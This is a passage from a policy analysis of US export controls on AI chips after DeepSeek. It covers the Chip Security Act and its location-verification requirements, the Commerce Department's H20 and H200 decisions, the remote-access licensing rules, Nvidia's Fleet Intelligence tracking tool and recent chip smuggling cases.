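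The check is most useful against smuggling. If a front company in Malaysia bought H100s with location verification and sent them on to China, the chips could no longer reply quickly to a server near Malaysia. If the exporter saw the failed checks and treated them as credible information, the bill would require it to tell BIS. Investigators could then visit the site and stop further sales to the buyer, but the first chips would already be in China and still working.

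"That doesn't actually stop you from stealing the chips," Foster acknowledged, which was why he also wanted the licence lock. He described a Singapore data centre that Nvidia had inspected and approved, but that inspectors found empty a week or two later. Regular location checks could have revealed the move within days, without a second visit.

His own version of the check would have been much more precise than the country-level system in the 2024 papers. Each data centre would hold a trusted device, possibly a locked iPhone that reports its position through satellites, and every chip would have to respond to it within 10 microseconds. Light travels 3 kilometres in that time, so the chip could be at most 1.5 kilometres away, since the signal has to go both ways. Checking 100,000 chips one after another would take one second, not counting other delays. The weak point is that a smuggler who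 could feed the phone a false position could take it to China along with the chips.

The bill is better suited to the alleged Blackwell smuggling, in which smugglers waited for an inspection before taking the servers apart, than to anything connected with V3 or R1. Location checks can continue after a one-time inspection. But the smugglers could have disconnected the servers and blamed a network fault or a security policy, and the bill does not say whether a chip's failure to respond counts as credible information. The bill would also have come too late for many of these chips. Even if Congress had passed it on the day Cotton introduced it, the 180-day period would have run until 4 November 2025, about a month before The Information published its report.

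Supporters of the bill have overstated the evidence that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were smuggled. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, cites Reuters as reporting that smugglers brought the chips into China for DeepSeek's latest model. But the official Reuters quoted would not say how DeepSeek got them.

The location check would have found nothing wrong when a Chinese company rented chips and used them over the internet, because the chips would not have moved. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection to the bill. Workload verification might eventually reveal such use, but the bill would only have the Secretary study it. Moolenaar and Gottheimer supported a separate bill on cloud access, described in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export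 controls for AI chips*, so at least two sponsors recognised that location checks would not be enough.

Defenders of the Chip Security Act reply that it is meant to catch future diversion, whatever DeepSeek did in 2023. Estimates of the scale of smuggling support their case. Mulligan cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, ten times the number of H100s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from tens of thousands to one million. FDD Action cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips was smuggled over three months of 2025. A location check would be one way to test Jensen Huang's claim in May 2025, reported in The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, that there was "no evidence" of diversion.

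The sponsors increasingly cited newer incidents to argue for the bill. Cotton cited smuggling through Malaysia in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), and Moolenaar cited a new indictment in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. In March 2026 Cotton and Huizenga cited the Super Micro prosecution when they asked Lutnick to begin carrying out parts of the bill without waiting for Congress (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). These incidents are a good defence of the bill, but by relying on them the sponsors give up the claim that V3 and R1 showed the need for it.

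### Could a security feature make chips less secure?

Some opponents objected to the location feature regardless of its effect on smuggling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed deliberate weaknesses in encryption, argued that the feature would give hackers a new target. Chipmakers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location system could learn where sensitive government or military computers were. A worse flaw might let the attacker disable them. Either flaw could remain in older chips for as long as they were in use.

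The group compared the bill with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. The government said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access system. Only one commercial phone used the chip.

Supporters answer that a location check needs no access to a customer's data. Tao Burga told Mulligan that timing a chip's reply would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip" and not even its exact position. The comparison with Clipper is weak for a simple timing check, which has a chip sign a random number, because the Clipper chip gave the government a way to read private messages. New firmware can still contain mistakes, but Nvidia and other chipmakers already accept that risk when they issue firmware updates.

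The objection is much stronger against a remote lock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that manufacturers "would install a kill switch". This overstates the bill, which would only require the Secretary to study one. But the Secretary could later mandate it, and an attacker who gained control of the licensing system could then shut down chips in hospitals or power networks. Foster proposed dividing the licensing key among six countries, so that any four could issue a licence together. This would guard against one untrustworthy government or one stolen share of the key, but not against a fault in the chip's firmware.

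The original text fails to apply its safeguards to the location check, which has the shortest deadline. The Secretary must assess new vulnerabilities, costs and effects on performance only before requiring further mechanisms, and must "prioritize confidentiality" only when putting those into effect, though Cotton's release promised confidentiality for chip security mechanisms in general. The optional record of every exported chip's location and user would also be valuable to a foreign spy, even if the chips themselves were secure.

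Data centres that stay off the internet for security pose another difficulty. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies could use periodic on-site audits at these sites. The May 2025 text does not clearly allow this. It would let the Secretary verify a chip's location by any appropriate method, but only after the exporter had fitted the chip with a mechanism of its own.

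## The Commerce Department's chip policy after DeepSeek, 2025–2026

The Commerce Department could act on chips without waiting for Congress because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require export licences and change their conditions without first asking for public comment. In April 2025 BIS used this power to restrict the H20, as both of the early letters about DeepSeek had asked. Three months later the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again, and in December President Trump approved sales of a much more powerful one. BIS also issued guidance and new licence rules to prevent diversion, but by the end of November 2026 it was not known to have required location checks on exported chips.

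### The H20 restriction of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Since October 2023 BIS had judged chips mainly by their processing power, so the H20 had not needed a licence. The new requirement was based on the features that made the H20 good at running models.

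Officials gave two reasons for the restrictions and did not mention DeepSeek in either. They told Nvidia that customers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. A Commerce spokesperson told reporters only that the department was acting on Trump's directive to protect national and economic security. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported this statement alongside Trump's January order for a review of export controls, which he had signed before Congress took any interest in DeepSeek.

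The United States had restricted the sale of chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, including chips that otherwise needed no licence. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July 2025, Moolenaar put the threshold for a supercomputer at 200,000 trillion operations a second and estimated that about 4,550 H20s would reach it (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). That is 44 trillion operations a second per chip, which is low because the definition uses more precise arithmetic than AI training does. DeepSeek is thought to have had about 30,000 H20s, enough for six such supercomputers, although SemiAnalysis believed that the company's chips were spread over several sites.

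Outside experts did cite DeepSeek when discussing the restrictions. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, quoted the Institute for Progress as saying that DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was "likely in breach" of the supercomputer restrictions. If so, selling H800s for that cluster could have been unlawful even when the chip itself needed no licence. This is a more serious challenge to the legality of V3's chips than the talk of smuggled H100s. But whether the restriction applies depends partly on what the seller knew of the buyer's plans, and no authority is known to have brought a case over V3.

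Nellis and Freifeld also cited a February Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s because of booming demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models. This increase in orders is the most plausible link between DeepSeek and the restriction. Chinese companies suddenly needed many more chips to run models for users, and the H20 was the best Nvidia chip they could lawfully buy. So an official who worried about the H20 had more reason to act in April than in December, regardless of which chips DeepSeek had used to train R1. But no official is on record as having reasoned this way.

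Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. AMD, whose MI308 also needed a licence, expected to lose up to $800 million. Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion charge, nearly equal to its $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

### The reversal of July 2025

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The licence requirement stayed in place, but Commerce would now approve applications. Jensen Huang had met Trump a few days earlier. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick citing a New York Times report that Trump had made the decision by the end of that hour-long meeting. They complained that Trump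 had apparently not consulted the departments responsible for the controls (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

Officials gave two explanations for the reversal. The first was trade with China, which had restricted exports of critical minerals. Lutnick told a reporter that "we put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip". The second, also from Bessent, was that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia and push customers towards foreign suppliers. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a chip that China could easily replace would have been worth little in a negotiation.

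Krishnamoorthi and Meeks also said the reversal conflicted with testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS. On 12 June he had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that controls rested on an assessment of national security and foreign policy, and he firmly denied approving any to gain leverage in trade talks. Kessler may have been right about the April control, since an administration can impose a control for security reasons and trade it away later. But the reversal weakened any future claim that security alone decided what China could buy.

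None of these explanations mentioned DeepSeek, but Moolenaar mentioned it near the start of his objection. Besides mistakenly claiming that H20s had enabled R1, he argued more convincingly that large supplies of H20s could help China offer powerful models free of charge, as DeepSeek had done with R1, until they became the world's standard. He also doubted that Huawei could replace Nvidia. Kessler estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, roughly the number already installed in one American data centre, xAI's Colossus.

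Moolenaar proposed that Commerce stop comparing the H20 with American chips and compare it with the chips Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers. The export limit would then sit slightly above the best of those Chinese chips and rise as they improved. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under a fixed limit. It would also make the limit depend on disputed estimates of Huawei's progress, and anyone who wanted more exports could argue for them by giving a higher estimate.

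Krishnamoorthi had signed the January letter about DeepSeek with Moolenaar, but in July he and Meeks did not mention the company. They objected to any use of security controls as bargaining material. Other Democrats, including Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, warned in a letter that the chips would advance China's AI, and a group of former officials and researchers called the decision a "strategic misstep" in another. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) describes both letters.

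### The H200, from announcement to rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It is therefore a better chip than DeepSeek's H800s, which Warren and Hawley had called an export control failure ten months before the announcement.

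Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Bloomberg reported that another reason was White House officials' conclusion that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Moolenaar quoted this report in a letter of 12 December, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, and replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips, 384 against 72. He argued that what mattered for AI was a country's total computing power, and that the United States had about three quarters of the world's.

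In January, Moolenaar had cited DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls were too loose. In December he used the company to make nearly the opposite point, writing that it was "forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips" and that Trump's controls had been "highly effective". Both points can be true if the controls became tighter after DeepSeek bought its H800s. But Moolenaar presented The Information's disputed account of smuggled Blackwells as established fact, and large-scale smuggling would also show that buyers could evade the controls.

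Warren and six other Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick on the same day. They cited Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip ban and asked, "Would you approve an export license for the H200 to DeepSeek?" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Trump's phrase "approved customers" had left that question open.

The rule that BIS published in January 2026 did not settle it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The first figure is more than four times the 4,800 that had triggered the controls in 2022. Among the conditions are these:

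- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

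The limit on numbers is generous, since Nvidia could ship up to 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million to American customers. That is ten times the number of Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek could use. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. A company on a US blacklist would still face the restrictions that came with its listing, but the conditions do not single out DeepSeek.

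Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (*Bureau of Industry and Security's Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China (2026)*). Neither his statement nor the reasons BIS gave at the start of the rule mention DeepSeek. Those opening pages also don't list location verification among the conditions, although the laboratory test shows that BIS was willing to attach technical checks to a licence. The test confirms a chip's capabilities before it leaves the United States. After that, the only safeguards against a Chinese buyer passing the chip to the military would be the buyer's own security procedures and any later inspection.

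The rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they put their chips. BIS would consider an application to send H200s to a company's data centre in Shenzhen but presume denial for the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

### Guidance, money and trackers

The Trump administration's first step on chip diversion was to remove a control. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which Warren and Hawley had asked Lutnick to strengthen because of DeepSeek. Lutnick had promised strong enforcement at his confirmation hearing, but he dropped the rule without having a replacement ready.

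At the same time, BIS issued guidance to help companies recognise diversion, with warning signs such as a customer with no record of buying advanced chips before the 2022 controls, or a data centre without enough power and cooling for its order. The guidance fits the case of the Malaysian shell company. But BIS asked exporters to look harder at buyers and did not ask them to fit chips with a way to report their location.

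The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this left companies unsure whether some of its provisions still applied, including those that restated older BIS guidance. Doubts also arose over foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that advanced chips needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Blackwells without licences before then, though Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. If there was one, a company could have acquired the chips abroad without smuggling them, and a location check would have found them at their declared location.

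The administration also asked for more enforcement funding. BIS had about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the administration requested $303 million for 2026, nearly 60% more. Congress provided about $235 million, an increase of 23%. The request is evidence of a change in priorities, because the administration was cutting many other agencies. But BIS was starting from a very low base, and reportedly had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

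Location verification entered official policy with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that Commerce, the National Security Council and the White House science office work with industry to explore "new and existing location verification features" that could confirm chips were not in countries of concern. It came out nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal. The administration was willing to sell China more chips openly while looking for better ways to stop secret sales, which makes sense if it aimed to control the trade and profit from it. The recommendation set no deadline and created no duty for chipmakers.

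In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China, some in the packaging and some inside the servers. A tracker follows one shipment that investigators already suspect, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. A location check could cover every shipment, including those nobody suspected. The two methods work well together, because investigators could use a failed location check to decide which buyer's next order to track.

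### The request to start without Congress

On 20 March 2026, after prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Super Micro, Cotton and Huizenga wrote to Lutnick about the Chip Security Act. They asked that Commerce begin carrying out some of the bill's provisions before it passed, "including requiring technical anti-diversion solutions for advanced chips" (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). They argued that the checks would let American companies sell abroad "with greater peace of mind" and open new markets.

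Most of the evidence in Cotton and Huizenga's letter came from criminal cases and investigations, but it also included DeepSeek. They cited a US official's claim that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably in a Chinese data centre. They did not mention V3 or R1. The most effective evidence came from Commerce itself, which made it hard for Lutnick to deny that the problem existed. Kessler had said that the smuggling BIS caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg", and David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, had testified that chip smuggling was among his top priorities.

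In their letter, Cotton and Huizenga did not say which provisions should come first, how accurate a check should be or when it should start. BIS could have met their request with a pilot programme or a condition on some licences, but it is not known to have done either.

### Licences for remote access and five countries

The next large change was *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November. It mainly concerned the remote use of chips rather than their shipment. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). DeepSeek could therefore generally use restricted chips in foreign data centres without breaking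 US rules.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million. An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so about 750 such chips reach the threshold:

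12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

The H800 has about the same processing power. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3 would score about 33 million, and the 512 it used for R1 would score about 8 million. If DeepSeek had rented those chips abroad, the rule would have covered the cluster for V3 but not the smaller one for R1. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated providers. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must communicate constantly, but practical for running a finished model for users.

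The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had demanded strict licensing for Singapore and similar countries nearly 22 months earlier, in their letter about DeepSeek. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore in one quarter. Nvidia said that American customers accounted for 99% of its Singapore-billed revenue from controlled data-centre chips. Because of the exemption, the licence requirement will affect far less of Nvidia's business than the total it bills in Singapore.

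The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not mention DeepSeek, but it states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for BIS to announce about its own rule, and it suggests that the pressure for it came from elsewhere in the government.

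Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. News reports had revealed his relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. Huang disputes that the executive was a Chinese asset, PBS reported in December. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and a rule of this length probably took longer to write than the few days between the first reports and its release, so the scandal may explain its timing better than its contents.

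The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the rule do not include a general requirement for location verification on chips. The rule relies on licences, reports and customer checks. These can reveal a Chinese company behind a cloud contract, which a location check cannot, but they depend on honest data centres and accurate paperwork.

### Nvidia's own location check

By then Nvidia had built the kind of tool Cotton and Huizenga wanted. It announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional for customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had reportedly already required Southeast Asian cloud companies to join a monitoring programme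 if they wanted official partner status.

Fleet Intelligence began as both a management tool and a security tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as free software that shows customers where their chips are around the world, monitors whether the chips are working properly and checks their integrity cryptographically. The first two functions are useful to an honest data centre operator regardless of export rules. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

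The system estimates location from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This appears to be the principle Brass and Aarne set out in 2024. It has the same limits, since a slow reply proves little and a copied key could fool the system. It is unclear what Nvidia will do about customers whose chips stop replying.

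Fleet Intelligence, like any location check, cannot show who is using a chip. The November rule would cover a neocloud in Malaysia that rented many Blackwells to DeepSeek, provided the neocloud knew and admitted who its customer was.

Coverage is a larger problem for now. Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about half as many as xAI had in Colossus alone in mid-2025. The new requirement will increase that number, but it applies only to companies that present themselves as cloud providers. A shell company could claim to be another kind of business or buy its servers from a reseller. Continuous checks could have exposed the reported Blackwell scheme only if the buyer had been required to run the software.

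Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it would be checking customers it wants to sell to. It announced the requirement days before Huang was due to testify to Congress, and a voluntary programme is easier to relax than a law. Still, Nvidia's decision undercuts the argument that location checks are impractical, because the largest AI chipmaker is now imposing them on its customers.

The new licence requirements may encourage others to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin about the extra work for honest customers who had already passed screening. But he said his company would use the software if promising to do so helped get its sales approved. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri suggested in 2024 that BIS create this incentive. BIS now requires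 licences for the countries where it would matter most, but has not publicly said that using the software will improve an applicant's chances.

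## The Chip Security Act and the 2027 defence bill

The Chip Security Act got its first committee vote in March 2026, ten months after Huizenga introduced it in the House. By then its supporters had rewritten it so that an exporter could comply without receiving any signal from a chip. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the defence bill for 2027. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures to it that might never get a separate vote.

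### The first attempt, in 2025

The rewriting began within two months of the bill's introduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July, extended the deadline for the first location checks from 180 days to a year and let companies use inspections instead of software. It also removed workload verification from the Commerce Secretary's study, along with the item on modifying illicitly acquired chips, the last remnant of Foster's licence lock.

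At the end of August, Huizenga tried to attach the revised bill to the 2026 defence bill. His discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was unfinished. A bracketed note in the section on exporters' duties reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The attempt failed, and the Chip Security Act was still a separate bill the following spring.

The GAIN AI Act, another chip measure, got further that year. It would have made Nvidia and other chip designers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it, and congressional leaders left it out of the final text in December. A month later BIS adopted a milder form of the idea in its H200 rule, which bars exports that would delay American orders. The Act's removal showed that such measures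 are vulnerable at the last stage, when a few leaders settle the final text in private.

### Approval in committee

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote sent the bill to the full House.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued mainly on military grounds. He said in a committee statement that AI chips were driving events on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine and shaping decisions about nuclear weapons. Huizenga stressed that the bill supported the administration's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and from "industry feedback". Companies clearly had some influence by then, since most of the changes since May 2025 made the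 bill easier to comply with.

Some supporters kept describing the stricter version of the bill. The day before the vote, FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) told members that the bill would require AI chips to have location verification before export. But the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the approved version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists location trackers as only one possibility, alongside on-site audits and legal attestations.

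The budget office expected the bill to cost BIS $12 million through 2031, which would pay for ten more employees at an average of $240,000 each a year. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The yearly cost, about $2.4 million, is roughly 1% of the agency's 2026 budget. None of the ten would inspect data centres, so if the Secretary relies on audits, either companies or existing BIS staff will have to carry them out.

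The estimate also leaves out most of what chipmakers would spend, because under the budget office's rules a new condition on a licence that a company already needs is not a mandate on the private sector. The low figure is therefore little evidence for or against the industry's complaint that the bill would be expensive to carry out.

### What the bill now requires

The fullest recent version is an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that Huizenga offered in the U.S. House of Representatives on 28 June 2026. Congressional negotiators may have changed it since. Its main requirement is that an exported chip have a security mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The requirement no longer contains the words "location verification". Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and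 any others the Secretary adds.

The amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. The American companies must also certify that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips.
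- "Ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, which is the method that Brass and Aarne described in 2024.
- Any other mechanism, or combination of them, that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a large American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement, while a little-known local firm might have to answer pings. That would put the strictest checks where the risk is highest, but the Secretary could also accept signed statements from nearly everyone.

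| Subject | Original bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and proposed rules after 270 |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern |
| Means | A mechanism fitted to the product | Audits, attestations, pings or other methods |
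| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The Secretary may require a report when a check fails |
| Later mechanisms | The Secretary must require any found appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
| Products covered | All in certain export classes, including some gaming cards | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Waiver | None | Allowed in some circumstances, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

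While other changes weaken the bill, at least one strengthens it. The original left unclear whether a chip's failure to respond counted as credible information that something was wrong. Under the amendment, the Secretary may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of the forbidden countries, after a reasonable time for repairs. If the Secretary uses this power, exporters could no longer ignore a server that a smuggler had unplugged.

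Asking only whether a chip is in China also suits the technology, since timing a message is better at ruling out China than at showing exactly where a chip is. However, the check may miss a move from Singapore to Malaysia, which can be the first leg of a smuggling route. If the owner has to answer pings, the chip should still fail the check once it reaches China.

Huizenga's amendment also deals with much of the security objection to the original bill. It doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, changes to hardware, or a feature that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. However, it doesn't forbid the Secretary to require them under other powers. It would also let data centres that stay off the internet comply through audits.

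To waive the requirements, the Secretary would have to make three findings: that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with the problem of rival foreign chips. The Secretary would first consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, and Congress would receive a detailed quantitative justification. The test is demanding on paper, but the Secretary would decide whether it was met.

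The most damaging change to the bill is that pings are now optional. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case and Foster's example of the emptied data centre suggest that smugglers already have practice at beating inspections. If the Secretary accepted an annual audit in Southeast Asia, the bill would add little to the visits that BIS and Nvidia already make.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This was a reasonable objection to pings, which researchers had tested on a modest scale but nobody had shown would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to cheat. It was a poor objection to audits and inventories, which companies have used for generations and which drafts of the bill had allowed since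 July 2025.

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review on 12 November. Foster said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

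Foster helped write the bill and has an interest in remembering the conversation this way. His account became much more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. His account doesn't necessarily contradict the association's letter, because the association was also writing on behalf of other chip designers, some of which may not have comparable software. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is also very different from catching a customer who has copied a chip's secret key.

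Nvidia's announcement could matter in a later dispute over the rules. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Once the largest AI chipmaker has a compulsory location check in use, companies will find it harder to argue that the Secretary should accept signed statements because nothing better exists.

### Three chip measures in one package

Two days after Huizenga offered his amendment, the House blocked debate on the defence bill by rejecting the rule for it, 198 votes to 224 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The rule would have allowed votes on 312 amendments, but it would also have joined the defence bill to a bill on voter eligibility. That is a more likely reason for the defeat than anything to do with chips. The House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*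 (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

In the Senate, the main step came in July. Sen. Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that the Indiana Republican Jim Banks reposted, cited multiple sources as saying that the manager's amendment would include three chip measures. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble and usually pass together. Besides the Chip Security Act, it was to contain these two:

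- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks championed, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The administration already forbids these sales to China, so the main effect would be to stop it from changing its mind.
- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Among other things, it would ban exports to China of a whole class of lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

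The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support. According to the news item, their inclusion was "a big win for China hawks", but the fate of the Senate's defence bill was still uncertain.

### The Nvidia scandal

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Jensen Huang disputes. They are also conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang less than two weeks later. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reported that President Trump had helped bring him back, which angered some members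 of Congress.

Officials struggled to see the problem in Megaspeed's paperwork because the company was formally Singaporean, so its suppliers did not need a licence. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by the New York Times, describes how the company grew. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but secured a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips.

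Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive Nvidia chips from other customers. This is a good argument for using pings to check a chip's location, because the checks stay with the chip when it is resold, while a seller's blacklist restricts only that seller.

The other mechanisms in the bill look weaker in light of this case. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, but the Singaporeans did not find enough evidence to charge her. The chips were probably not there, since Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, later said they "did not even enter Singapore" and went to other countries. Attestations could have failed too. Megaspeed was not American, but a Secretary who wanted evidence that it was reliable could have cited its Nvidia certificate.

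Even pings could have exposed only chips that Megaspeed may have sent on to China, not any that it may have kept in Malaysia for Alibaba to use remotely.

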